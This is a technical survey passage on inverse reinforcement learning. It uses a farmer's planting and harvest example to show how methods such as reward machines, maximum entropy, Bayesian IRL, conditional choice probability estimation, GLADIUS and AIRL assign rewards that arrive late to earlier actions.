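Suppose a buyer pays a premium of 5 for wheat that follows beans. The farmer's harvest is then worth 10 if the previous tenant grew beans and 5 if they grew wheat. Planting is worth 8.1 after beans and 4.05 after wheat, so a soft-optimal farmer plants 60 per cent of the time after beans and 2.5 per cent after wheat. If the two cases are equally common and the record omits the previous crop, the observer sees a single state, Field, in which the farmer plants 31 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that only the harvest brings a reward would conclude that every harvest is worth about 8.5, when each is actually worth either 10 or 5.

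Adding the previous crop to the state corrects the model. Field, Growing and Harvest each split into two, so the observer has two shares of plantings instead of one, but also eight unknown rewards instead of four. The extra share is useful only if some rewards do not depend on the previous crop. For example, if the previous crop affects only the harvest, the difference of 4.05 in log-odds must equal 0.81 times the premium, so the premium is 5. The observer still can't tell how much the farmer likes planting, because a farmer who gets 4.05 from planting, 5 from a harvest after beans and nothing from a harvest after wheat behaves exactly the same way.

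An observer who doesn't know which past events matter could make the whole history part of the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. A *reward machine* is a smaller memory with a finite number of nodes, including a starting node. Each state of the environment has a label, and whenever the environment enters a state, its label and the machine's current node determine the reward and the next node. The farmer's machine moves from its starting node to a "beans" node or a "wheat" node, depending on the previous crop. The label "harvest" then brings a reward of 10 in the beans node and 5 in the wheat node. The environment's state and the machine's node together form the state of an ordinary MDP.

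### Inferring the machine from behaviour

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) point out in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* that earlier methods for learning reward machines required observed rewards. They instead search for the most probable machine given the expert's behaviour. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, work out how much of the machine an observer can recover. Their observer knows the transition probabilities, the label of every state, and how a soft-optimal expert acts in each state after each possible sequence of labels up to some length. The expert knows the machine's current node, but the observer sees neither the nodes nor the rewards.

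Their main example is a robot that patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. From the same cell, the robot heads for different rooms depending on which room it visited last. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two sequences of labels, those sequences must have led to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. An expert may also act the same way at two different nodes, so matching actions do not show that two sequences led to the same node.

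The algorithm starts with a machine of one node. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a solution to a list of logical constraints, looks for transitions between nodes that are consistent with all the negative examples. If there are none, the algorithm adds a node and tries again, so it finds a machine with as few nodes as possible. It then fits rewards to this machine with the linear-algebra method from the group's earlier work on identifiability.

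If the record covers sequences of length |S|u², the learned machine is *policy-equivalent* to the true one, meaning that both lead to the same behaviour after every sequence of labels. |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. To prove this, Shehab and colleagues imagine running the two machines side by side in the environment. There are at most |S|u² combinations of a state and one node from each machine, so a longer sequence must repeat a combination. Cutting out the steps between the repeats leaves both machines at the same final nodes. Any disagreement after a long history therefore also appears after a shorter one.

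For the patrol, with at most four nodes, the formula gives a length of 256, but a length of six was enough in practice. The solver found six machines, which differed only in their node names. When a hallway was placed between the rooms, the length increased to nine because the robot took longer to reach each stage.

Policy equivalence does not determine how reward is split between an action and its delayed effect. For a machine with one node, it is the same equivalence as in ordinary IRL, so rewards that differ only by potential shaping still cannot be told apart. The algorithm could discover that the farmer's beans and wheat lead to different nodes, but not how much of the value of planting comes at planting and how much at harvest.

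Another of their examples shows that late rewards can also hide part of the memory. A robot that stacks blocks correctly gets a reward of 1 at every later step, while one that passes through a forbidden arrangement gets 0.2 once and then nothing. After either ending, the robot's actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random and its behaviour doesn't reveal which ending it reached. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted the behaviour. With a limit of three nodes, the algorithm found only one machine, apart from renaming, and it was smaller than the true one. A smaller machine can merge the two endings because, with γ = 0.9, a single reward of 10 for finishing the stack is worth as much as 1 per step forever. An algorithm that prefers small machines can therefore assign a late reward to an earlier event.

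These experiments assumed exact knowledge of the expert's policy. The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to an observer who has only demonstrations, and adds tests using a robotic arm and data from real mice.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the observer knows the labels. The same length of history is still sufficient, but the observer has more to work out. In the patrol, sequences of up to nine states produced 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. With a second algorithm, the observer asks how the expert would act after selected pairs of histories, chosen so that about half of the remaining candidate machines send both histories to the same node. This reduced the storage for negative examples to 0.15 gigabytes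 and halved the running time. An observer with a fixed set of records can't ask such questions.

### When the environment has a memory

The previous crop might matter for a different reason. Suppose every harvest is worth 10, but wheat leaves a disease in the soil that destroys half of the following crops just before harvest. Planting after wheat is again worth 4.05, so the farmer behaves as before. The observer can't tell whether the disease or the buyer is responsible without seeing what happens to crops planted after wheat, and a farmer who always acts optimally never plants any.

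*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) studies this problem for two candidate models of an environment with memory. It proves that if both models give the same probability to everything that can happen under the expert's policy, the odds between them stay the same however much data the observer collects. This can happen even if the expert visits every state. In one example, an agent sees a cue at the start of a maze and can then wait or run to the end. One model predicts that running will reveal the cue again, while the other has no memory and gives this a probability of one half. An agent that always waits will pass through every memory state of the first model without producing any evidence for or against it.

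Their algorithm, PEC, runs the two models side by side and looks for a reachable situation in which some action would have different results under each. If the expert's actions never lead to such a difference, the records cannot distinguish the models. Repeating the search with actions the expert never takes can then identify an experiment that would tell them apart, which for the farmer is planting after wheat. PEC gave the same answer as an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tested.

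A soft-optimal farmer performs this experiment by chance in about one in 40 seasons that follow wheat. But chance helps much less when the experiment needs several particular actions in a row. Murjani and Patel tested this with a corridor in which the informative action comes only at the far end. When the experiment took eight steps, 25 planned attempts typically favoured one model by a factor of about 10¹⁵, compared with about 2.5 for 25 random attempts.

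PEC helps establish how the environment works, which most IRL methods assume is known. It compares predictions about recorded events, so it can't determine an unrecorded reward. An observer who knew all about the disease would still have to work out whether the farmer enjoys planting.

### An expert who sees late

Shehab and colleagues distinguish memory that the task itself requires from memory that makes up for incomplete observation. An expert needs the second kind when its observations arrive late, which is different from its actions having delayed effects.

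Suppose a harvest is worth 10 if the soil was wet at planting and 5 if it was dry, and the farmer's soil reports arrive one step late. The last report said "dry", and the farmer has since irrigated the field, which works nine times out of ten. Planting is worth 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 4.05 ≈ 7.7, about the same as the wage, so the farmer plants half the time whether or not the irrigation worked. An observer with a sensor in the field would see the same planting rate in wet and dry soil, and might conclude that the farmer doesn't care about the soil.

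The usual remedy is an *augmented state*, which consists of the last observation and the actions taken since. If observations arrive Δ steps late, the augmented state at time t is

x_t = (s_{t−Δ}, a_{t−Δ}, …, a_{t−1}).

The augmented state contains everything the expert needs to estimate the present state, so the expert's problem becomes an ordinary MDP again. The reward for an action in an augmented state is the average of r(s_t,a_t) over the states the environment might now be in. In the soil example, the farmer plants 2.5 per cent of the time after a "dry" report and no irrigation. If planting brings no reward of its own, this shows that a harvest from dry soil is worth 5. How often the farmer plants after irrigation then shows that a harvest from wet soil is worth 10.

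There are |S||A|^Δ augmented states, so with four actions and a delay of five steps, there are 1,024 times as many states as before. If the reward could be any function of the augmented state, each augmented state would have its own unknown value. Requiring the reward to be an average of r(s,a) reduces the unknowns to the original |S||A|. The expert's behaviour still does not determine r, because shaping r with a potential Φ shapes the averaged reward with the expected value of Φ, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. Augmentation can therefore at best reduce the ambiguity to what it was without delayed observations.

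Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, use augmented states to learn from experts who act on delayed observations, as the operator of a remote surgical robot might. They trained experts to control bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with delays of 5, 10 and 25 steps. They paired each recorded action with the delayed observation the expert had when choosing it. Their method learns a reward by training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the imitator's (covered in a later section).

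With 1,000 demonstrations and a delay of 10 steps, the imitator scored 3,322 on the one-legged Hopper, and the expert scored 3,492. The best of three methods that used only the delayed observations scored 183. At a delay of 25 steps, the expert's score fell to 2,107 and the imitator's to 1,814.

The method needed a lot of data, though. With a delay of 10 steps, its score on HalfCheetah, another simulated body, was −11 with 100 demonstrations and 5,061 with 1,000. All these scores measure imitation, not whether the learned reward matches the expert's. The rival methods also chose actions without access to the recent ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of defining the reward on augmented states. Zhan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the performance gap between the two approaches. The limit grows with the delay, but it doesn't establish which approach is better, and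 it is above zero even with no delay.

### Tasks with stages

Progress through a task can also be missing from the recorded state. HIRL, the 2016 method by Krishnan and colleagues that rewards a robot for reaching sub-goals, infers the stages of a task from demonstrations. To find where the expert's way of moving changes, it models the motion as a series of linear pieces, marks the points where one piece gives way to the next, and groups these points by place and time across the demonstrations. Each group becomes a sub-goal. A list of zeros and ones records progress through the sub-goals, and an entry can change to 1 only after the entry before it has. Maximum-entropy IRL then fits weights to this list along with the usual features.

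The progress list helped most when the state was missing important information. In a version of the parking task that hid the car's speed, a car in the same position might need to pull forward or reverse, depending on the stage of the task. After 2,000 practice episodes, the success rate was 86 per cent with HIRL's rewards and less than 10 per cent for the baseline.

A change in how the expert moves is evidence of a new stage, but it doesn't show that the expert values reaching that stage. A farmer moves differently when ploughing and when sowing, and may value neither. The list also makes new explanations possible, because HIRL adds the weight for a sub-goal to the reward at every step after the expert reaches it. In the field example, a weight of 4.74 on "has planted", added in Growing and again in Harvest, explains the plantings without any reward for the harvest itself.

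Later work on animal behaviour often lets the reward change over time instead. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fits several rewards to an animal with several intentions. It also describes an earlier method in which the reward changes smoothly, as it might when an animal gets tired or full. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers a changing reward by subtracting discounted future value from fitted action values. Behaviour determines action values only up to an unknown amount in each state, so the recovered reward depends on the form assumed for those values. Letting the reward change freely at every step adds even more unknowns.

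### Records that stop before the payoff

Suppose every record in the original field example stops when the farmer reaches Growing. An observer who already knows that Growing leads to Harvest loses no information, because the farmer makes no choices after planting. An observer who doesn't know this may think the process ends there too, and then has to explain the plantings by a reward of 8.1 for planting, a reward of 9 for Growing, or some mixture of the two.

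For any record that stops after T steps, in an environment without chance, the identity for whole seasons becomes

Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) = Σ γᵗ r(s_t,a_t) + γᵀV(s_T) − V(s₀),

where the sums cover only the recorded steps. The term γᵀV(s_T) contains everything that happens afterwards. In the field example it is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the entire value of planting. Setting it to zero pushes later rewards back onto the recorded actions. Treating it as unknown avoids that mistake, but adds one unknown for each state in which a record can stop.

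A longer record helps only if it contains new information about the reward. *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) gives a test of this for controllers that minimise a weighted sum of features. The test uses a matrix built from the observed part of a trajectory. Further observations may raise the matrix's rank until it reaches a certain maximum, after which they add no new information about the reward.

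In the field example, recording one more choice lets the observer work out the reward for planting. Suppose, as before, that the farmer in Growing can sell the young crop for 8.5, and that the record stops just after the farmer decides whether to sell or wait. The farmer waits 62 per cent of the time, so waiting must be worth 0.5 more than selling, or 9. This makes the value of Growing 9.47. The farmer plants 70 per cent of the time, so planting is worth 8.53, which is 0.9 × 9.47. The observer can therefore conclude that planting brings no reward of its own, without seeing a harvest or knowing that one follows. The observer still can't tell whether the farmer waits for the harvest or because waiting itself is pleasant.

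## How is a reward computed when the environment's dynamics are known?

Suppose the recorded state is complete and the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Most methods that use this knowledge repeatedly propose a reward, solve the planning problem for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the expert's, and adjust the reward. The planning step connects a late effect to an early action.

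To compare the methods, we fix the wage at 7.7 and let the observer assign rewards only to planting (p) and the harvest (h). The observer can then infer from a soft-optimal farmer's choices only that p + 0.81h = 8.1. Every method that fits these choices returns a point on this line, and the point depends on the method.

### Making the expert the clear winner

Ng and Russell's linear programme, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, does not need the loop. It assumes that the expert always takes an optimal action, so the expert's policy already solves the planning problem and the programme only has to evaluate it. The inverse matrix in the feasibility condition evaluates the policy by adding up discounted future rewards.

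The programme selects the reward in the feasible set that most clearly favours the expert's choices over the alternatives. It adds up the gaps in value between the best and next-best action in each state, then subtracts a penalty c for each unit of reward, positive or negative. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that the programme also caps every reward, because the gaps could otherwise grow without limit. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the penalty favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states, and a larger c gives a simpler reward.

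Ng and Russell's rewards depended only on the state, but we can apply the same programme to planting and harvest. For a farmer who always plants, it maximises

p + 0.81h − 7.7 − c(|p| + |h|).

Each unit of reward for planting widens the gap by 1, and each unit for the harvest widens it by 0.81, but either one adds c to the penalty. With rewards capped at 10, the programme assigns 10 to each if c is below 0.81. If c is between 0.81 and 1, it assigns 10 to planting and 0 to the harvest. If c is above 1, it assigns 7.7 to planting, just enough to match the wage. Raising c therefore removes the harvest reward first, even though the harvest is the only thing this farmer wants.

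Real demonstrations are often too noisy for margin methods. Rawat and Rust relay the objection that these methods require the expert's behaviour to score higher than every alternative under a single reward, while real experts make mistakes and care about things that the features don't capture.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng's method does not require the expert to be optimal. It starts with any policy and computes its feature expectations. It then finds the weights, with squares summing to at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. A planning algorithm finds the best policy for those weights, and the search repeats with that policy included. When the margin falls to a chosen tolerance ε, the method stops and mixes the policies it has found so that their average feature expectations come within ε of the expert's.

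The field example can illustrate this method, with one feature each for the wage, planting and harvest. The farmer's feature expectations are 0.401, 0.599 and 0.485. If the first policy always takes the wage, its expectations are 1, 0 and 0. The weights that best separate the farmer from this policy are in the proportions −1 : 1 : 0.81. The best policy for these weights always plants, and its expectations are 0, 1 and 0.81. The farmer's expectations lie on the straight line between those of the two policies, so no weights make the farmer better than both, and the search ends. The method returns a policy that chooses at random between the wage and planting, and plants in 59.9 per cent of seasons.

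This reproduces the farmer's behaviour but doesn't yield a usable reward. The intermediate weights made planting better than the wage every time. A simpler version of the algorithm, which replaces the search for weights with a geometric projection, ends with weights of zero. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

### Maximum entropy

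Ziebart and colleagues objected that many mixtures of policies can match the same feature expectations, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing among them. Maximum entropy provides one. When transitions are certain, it gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. In a backward pass, start at the end, where every state has a score of 1. An action's score is the exponential of its reward times the score of the next state, and a state's score is the sum of its actions' scores.
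2. Divide each action's score by its state's score to get the probability of the action.
3. In a forward pass, start from the initial state and use these probabilities to calculate how often the model expects to visit each state.
4. Raise or lower each feature's weight in proportion to the expert's total for that feature minus the model's total.

The logarithm of a state's score is its soft value, so the backward pass includes the reward from the harvest in the value of planting. The difference in step 4 is also the gradient of the log-likelihood, so matching features and maximising the likelihood have the same solution.

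For the field example, we discount the rewards, which the original algorithm did not do. If p and h start at zero, the model predicts that the farmer almost never plants. The gradient is then 0.598 for planting and 0.485 for the harvest, which is 0.81 times as much. This ratio stays the same in every round because the harvest always comes two steps after planting. The two weights therefore grow in the same ratio until they reach the line p + 0.81h = 8.1, at p = 4.89 and h = 3.96.

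The principle of maximum entropy determines the probabilities of the paths, but it leaves the weights undetermined when features are collinear. The algorithm's final weights then depend on its starting weights. If the harvest weight had started at 5, the same algorithm would have stopped at 2.45 for planting and 6.98 for the harvest.

### Random transitions

Ziebart and colleagues' formula for random transitions includes the transition probabilities as factors. They presented it as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced it with the causal version, which leads to the soft Bellman equation.

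In the backward pass, the original method averages the exponentials of the outcomes' values, while the causal method averages the values themselves. Suppose again that hail destroys half of all plantings on the first day. Planting then has an effective value of log(½e^8.1 + ½e^0) = 7.41 under the original method and 4.05 under the causal method. This is why the original method predicted planting in 43 per cent of seasons when the true share was 2.5 per cent. Rawat and Rust call this bias risk-seeking.

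Modelling whole trajectories can also make the expert look short-sighted, as Cao and colleagues pointed out. The probability of a soft-optimal expert's trajectory is the product of the transition probabilities and a factor π(a|s) for each action. The maximum-entropy formula has exp(r(s,a)) in place of π(a|s). The two formulas match factor by factor when the expert's value is the same in every state.

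By Theorem 1, some reward always fits this description. Cao and colleagues show that an observer who fits the trajectory formula with a reward that may vary freely over time would estimate the reward as the expert's advantage, up to a constant at each step. In the original field example, this estimate is the log-policy reward, which assigns zero reward to the harvest.

When transitions are deterministic, the formula does not force this reading, because a discounted harvest reward of 10 gives the same path probabilities as a reward for planting. With hail, half of the farmer's plantings survive, but the formula predicts that more than half will survive if the harvest has any positive reward. It therefore fits the recorded seasons exactly only if the harvest is worth nothing and planting is worth 4.05. The causal method fits the same seasons with any planting reward p and harvest reward h for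 which p + 0.405h = 4.05, and these include the true reward.

### Rust's nested fixed point

Econometricians developed a similar algorithm earlier. Rust's *nested fixed-point algorithm* has an outer loop that adjusts the reward parameters to raise the likelihood of the recorded choices. An inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each set of parameters tried.

The simplest inner loop starts with values of zero and applies the equation repeatedly, so a late reward moves back one step per pass. With the true reward in the field example, Harvest gets its value of 10 in the first pass, Growing gets 9 in the second, and planting gets 8.1 in the third. Kang proves that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, cutting the error to 1 per cent of its initial size could take about 460 passes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists typically use Newton's method instead,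 which needs only a few rounds, although the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states.

Hotz and Miller (1993) avoid solving the problem again for each trial reward. They estimate the choice probabilities directly from the record, then calculate how much of each feature every action will eventually bring if the expert continues to behave that way. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this calculation is needed only once, and estimating the weights becomes an ordinary problem of one-off choices. For planting, the calculation gives 1 unit of planting and 0.81 of harvest. The method loses some precision because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the weights. Aguirregabiria and Mira recover this precision by updating the probabilities and repeating the procedure. Rawat and Rust also report that Oğuz and Bray (2026) sped up estimation up to a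 thousandfold with a different way to avoid re-solving the problem.

These methods use the model's assumptions, such as a known replacement cost for bus engines, to select a reward from the feasible set. If the assumptions are too weak, the likelihood has a flat ridge instead of a peak. In the field example, the ridge is the line p + 0.81h = 8.1. An outer loop may still stop somewhere on the ridge and return a reward. However, the usual formula for standard errors fails there because it requires the likelihood to curve in every direction, so an analyst who checks will notice the problem. Adding a penalty creates a unique peak, and this check then no longer reveals the problem.

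### What size penalties do to late rewards

All the rewards in this table fit the original record exactly. The last column gives the share of plantings each predicts if the crop needs one more step to grow.

| How the split is chosen | Planting | Harvest | Plantings with an extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| Smallest sum of squares | 4.89 | 3.96 | 52% |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 8.10 | 0 | 60% |
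| Gradient ascent from p = 0, h = 5 | 2.45 | 6.98 | 46% |
| Exponentiated gradient from p = h = 0.01 | 6.55 | 1.91 | 56% |

The exponentiated gradient multiplies weights instead of adding to them. Ziebart and colleagues used it in their experiments and noted that its effect is similar to that of an absolute-value penalty. Here it moves most of the reward to planting, even though the objective contains no penalty.

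Size penalties favour early features more strongly as the delay grows. If one feature follows another after k steps, a squared penalty gives the late feature γᵏ times the weight of the early one. Discounting then multiplies the late feature's contribution to the value by γᵏ again. With γ = 0.9, the harvest accounts for 40 per cent of the value of planting when the delay is two steps, but would account for only 1.5 per cent if the delay were 20 steps, regardless of what the farmer wanted.

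The result also depends on the units. If the observer records each harvest as 100 sacks of grain, minimising the sum of squares gives 0.1 to each sack, or 10 to the harvest, and only 0.001 to planting. This is very close to the true reward, but only by luck, because recording the hours spent planting could shift reward back to planting. Scaling the features so that both contribute equally to the value of planting removes the bias towards early features. A squared penalty then splits the value evenly, with 4.05 for planting and 5 for the harvest before discounting, but this split is still arbitrary.

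### Letting a prior decide

Bayesian IRL makes the choice explicit. Ramachandran and Amir combine a prior distribution over rewards with the probability of the expert's actions under each reward, which gives a posterior distribution instead of a single answer. They assume the expert is Boltzmann-rational, so the algorithm computes ordinary optimal action values for each reward it tries, and these values include the later effects of early actions. The algorithm explores the possible rewards by random sampling.

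With unlimited data, the posterior lies entirely on the line p + 0.81h = 8.1, and the prior alone determines how probability is spread along it. Suppose the observer's priors for p and h are both normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The posterior means are 4.89 and 3.96, the same as with a squared penalty, but the observer also learns how uncertain the rewards still are. The harvest's reward has a standard deviation of 7.8, so it could easily be anywhere from −11 to 19.

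An observer who believes that few people have strong feelings about planting could give p a prior standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean for the harvest is then 9.85, with a standard deviation of 1.2. This estimate is close to the truth because the belief about planting was right. The same prior would produce the same narrow posterior for a farmer who loved planting, but the estimate would be wrong.

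Adding a penalty on the reward also amounts to choosing a prior. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir found Ng and Russell's method corresponds to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. An analyst who adds an absolute-value penalty for convenience is therefore making an assumption about what experts want.

A prior that assumes nothing is hard to find. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that a uniform prior, with every reward between −1 and 1 equally likely, can make some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen any data. They propose limiting the values and advantages instead of the rewards, which makes all the relevant policies equally likely. They also prove that the policy with the smallest average loss over the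 feasible set is the best policy for the set's average reward, or *centroid*.

For a soft-optimal expert, the centroid is log π(a|s), up to scale. This follows from Theorem 1, in which each feasible reward is log π(a|s) plus terms in a free value function v. If v(s) is equally likely to be anywhere between −C and C, it averages to zero, and so do those terms. For an expert who always acts optimally, the centroid in the states the expert visits is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. This is one of the degenerate rewards described earlier.

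The centroid is easy to estimate because it requires only counting the expert's actions, not solving a planning problem. It also leads to an optimal policy in the original environment. But it assigns no reward to delayed effects, since averaging over all possible values of the future cancels them out. Lazzati and Metelli tested centroids on 100-cell grids where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's recorded actions. That is a reasonable default if the observer knows nothing else, but a poor one if the expert chose those actions for where they led.

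### Learning from road trips

Road networks have provided the largest tests of these methods. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 test trips, the most likely route under their model covered 78.8 per cent of the driver's actual route by distance. The figure was 75.3 per cent for a margin method and 72.4 per cent for the route with the shortest expected time.

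They also compared their model with the Boltzmann-rational one used in Bayesian IRL, which reached 77.7 per cent. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two share a first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational driver is equally likely to take either first road, so the route with its own first road gets a probability of one half and the other two get a quarter each.

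*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) extended the approach to about 200 million states. Its algorithm assumes that drivers weigh all possible routes for the next H steps and follow the single best route after that. The algorithm becomes a margin method when H = 0, Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and maximum entropy when H is unlimited. In tests in nine cities, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy.

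The choice of planning model mattered less than having a detailed reward. The best version predicted a driver's exact route 50.3 per cent of the time, but the same algorithm's accuracy fell to 45.5 per cent with a simple linear reward. Accuracy was 50.1 per cent for maximum entropy, 49.9 per cent for Bayesian IRL and 42.7 per cent for travel times with hand-tuned penalties. The significance threshold for such differences was a lenient p-value of 0.122.

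Most of the 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual road segments, with an absolute-value penalty to keep most of them small. Some of these adjustments correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data marked a popular route as private property because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, though drivers presumably have no preference for the gate itself.

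To save computing time, Barnes and colleagues merged each state that had a single exit into the next state and added their features together. In one test, this cut the number of states from about 124,000 to 84,000 and more than doubled the training speed, with no loss of accuracy. A stretch of road without a turning is like Growing in the field example, because drivers make no choice there. For a linear reward, only the total of the features along that stretch therefore matters.

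Potential shaping cannot be detected even from 110 million trips to many different destinations. For example, drivers might enjoy each metre of descent as much as they dislike each metre of climbing. These feelings would add up to the same total on every route between the same two points, so the choice of route could never reveal them.

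## How is a reward learned from recordings alone?

The methods in the previous section assume that the observer can look up where each action leads. Suppose the observer has only a log of steps, each recording a state, the action the expert took there and the next state. The frequency of each action in a given state estimates the policy, whose logarithm gives advantages, not rewards. To get a reward from the advantages by Theorem 1, the observer has to choose v, the value of each state, and more data does not help with this choice. The observer also has to estimate the average of v over the states that can follow each action, which more data makes more accurate.

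The log may also contain few records of where an action leads, because the expert usually avoids it. Suppose that, in the version of the field example where a dealer buys young crops for 8.5 and ripe ones for 9.5, hail destroys half of all plantings on the first day. Planting is then worth 0.9 × ½ × 9.76 = 4.39 against a wage of 7.7, and the farmer plants in only 3.5 per cent of seasons, or about 35 times in a thousand. With so few plantings, uncertainty about how many crops survive the hail gives the estimated reward for planting a standard error of about 0.74. Uncertainty about how often the farmer plants adds only 0.17.

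### Simulating the anchor action

Hotz and Miller's *conditional choice probability* estimation, which the previous section described for rewards built from features, can also use an anchor action a₀ with a known reward r₀. The value of a state is then the expected discounted total of

r₀(s) − log π(a₀|s)

along a path on which the expert takes the anchor at every step. The observer can estimate this total by simulation. Starting from the state in question, the program takes the anchor every time, draws each next state from a transition model fitted to the log, and adds up the terms. Kang warns against drawing the simulated actions from the expert's own policy, because that solves a different equation. If the dealer buys crops, the anchor ends the process and the path has a single term, which gives Growing the value of 9.76 found earlier. For Rust's buses, a simulated superintendent who replaces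 the engine every month never gets far from zero miles, so the total depends on only a few states.

Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm plans on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so high-dimensional states take it much longer to compute. Hotz and Miller's method avoids this grid but needs a good transition model, which takes more data to learn when there are more state variables. With d continuous state variables and N records, the error of a flexible model shrinks only as N^(−c/d), where c depends on how smooth the transitions are. The simulation then carries this error through roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

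In 2019, Adusumilli and Eckardt proposed methods that don't need a transition model. One of them, *temporal-difference learning*, goes through the recorded steps in which the expert took the anchor and moves each state's estimated value towards the anchor's term plus the discounted estimate for the next recorded state. These estimates can diverge. In Kang's example, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, every reward is zero and γ = 0.99. The model has one parameter θ and values state 1 at θ and state 2 at 2θ. Each update in state 1 pushes θ towards 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ. If 99 per cent of the records come from state 1, θ grows without limit, even though θ = 0 would give the correct value of zero for both states.

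The inverse problem is prone to this failure because the log records the expert's actions, while the equation describes someone who always takes the anchor action. Adusumilli and Eckardt's other method holds the old value estimates fixed while fitting new ones, so each round is an ordinary regression. The estimates can still fail to converge, and if they do converge, they are correct only if the model can represent the true values.

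### Why one next state is not enough

Another approach is to look for values that satisfy the Bellman equation as closely as possible, by minimising the squared gap between Q(s,a) and r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. The log contains one next state for each step, not the average over all of them. Using V(s') in place of its average gives the right gap on average, but not the right squared gap:

average squared gap = (true gap)² + γ²Var(V(s')).

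The last term is called *double-sampling bias*, because two independent next states for the same state and action would remove it. A longer log does not shrink it. Because this term depends on V, minimising the total favours values that differ little between lucky and unlucky outcomes.

The field example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the hail and the dealer remain, and the observer knows that planting brings no reward of its own but does not know the wage. Planting is then the anchor in Field, and the dealer's prices are the anchors in Growing and Harvest. After a planting, V(s') is either V(Growing) or 0, so the extra term is 0.81 × V(Growing)²/4, and lowering V(Growing) reduces it. The dealer's price pulls V(Growing) back towards 9.76, but the farmer sells only 0.142 young crops per planting, and the best compromise is 4.0. The observer would then infer a reward of 5.1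 for the wage instead of 7.7 and −5.7 for waiting instead of 0, even though the choice probabilities would still fit perfectly.

GLADIUS (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) corrects this bias without a transition model. It trains a network for Q on two losses. The negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions fixes the differences in Q between actions within each state. The squared Bellman gap, computed only for anchor actions, whose rewards are known, fixes the level of Q in each state. A second network, ζ(s,a), learns to predict V(s') from the state and action. Its average squared prediction error estimates the variance of V(s'), so GLADIUS subtracts γ² times that error from the Bellman loss. Training alternates between the two networks. In the hail example, ζ settles at half of V(Growing), the subtraction cancels the extra term exactly, and V(Growing) returns to 9.76.

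The network ζ also supplies the average that the observer needs to calculate the reward of every recorded action:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

Under suitable assumptions, the error in Q has one part that shrinks as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of records, and another that shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of training steps. The networks must be able to represent the true functions, and their outputs at the recorded points must respond to the parameters independently enough. Kang shows that linear models with independent features meet this last condition, as do very wide networks that stay close to their initial parameters. The guarantee covers only states the expert visits. It also assumes that the anchor's reward is correct. If that reward were wrong, GLADIUS would converge on a shaped reward.

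### Telling the expert from an imitator

Adversarial methods use interaction with the environment as well as recordings. In Ho and Ermon's *generative adversarial imitation learning* (2016), a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from an imitator's, while the imitator learns to produce pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. If the imitation becomes perfect, the discriminator's best output is a probability of ½ for every pair, which contains no information about the reward.

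Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL, known as AIRL, gives the discriminator a structure from which one can read a reward. It scores each move from s to s' by

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h a shaping potential. The discriminator's probability that the move came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the imitator's current policy. Including π allows for the fact that the imitator may produce an action often simply because it already favours that action. Training alternates between improving D on fresh samples and improving the imitator, whose reward is log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s). Averaged over the imitator's actions, this is f plus the entropy of its policy, so the imitator becomes a soft-optimal agent for the score f.

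Kang (2026) examines what f is when the training succeeds completely. The imitator then matches the expert and D = ½ everywhere, which requires exp(f) = π(a|s). So f is the logarithm of the expert's choice probability, which is the advantage. The observer could get this without adversarial training, by counting actions in the recordings or fitting a classifier to them. Adversarial training can reveal more about the reward only through the split of f into g and h.

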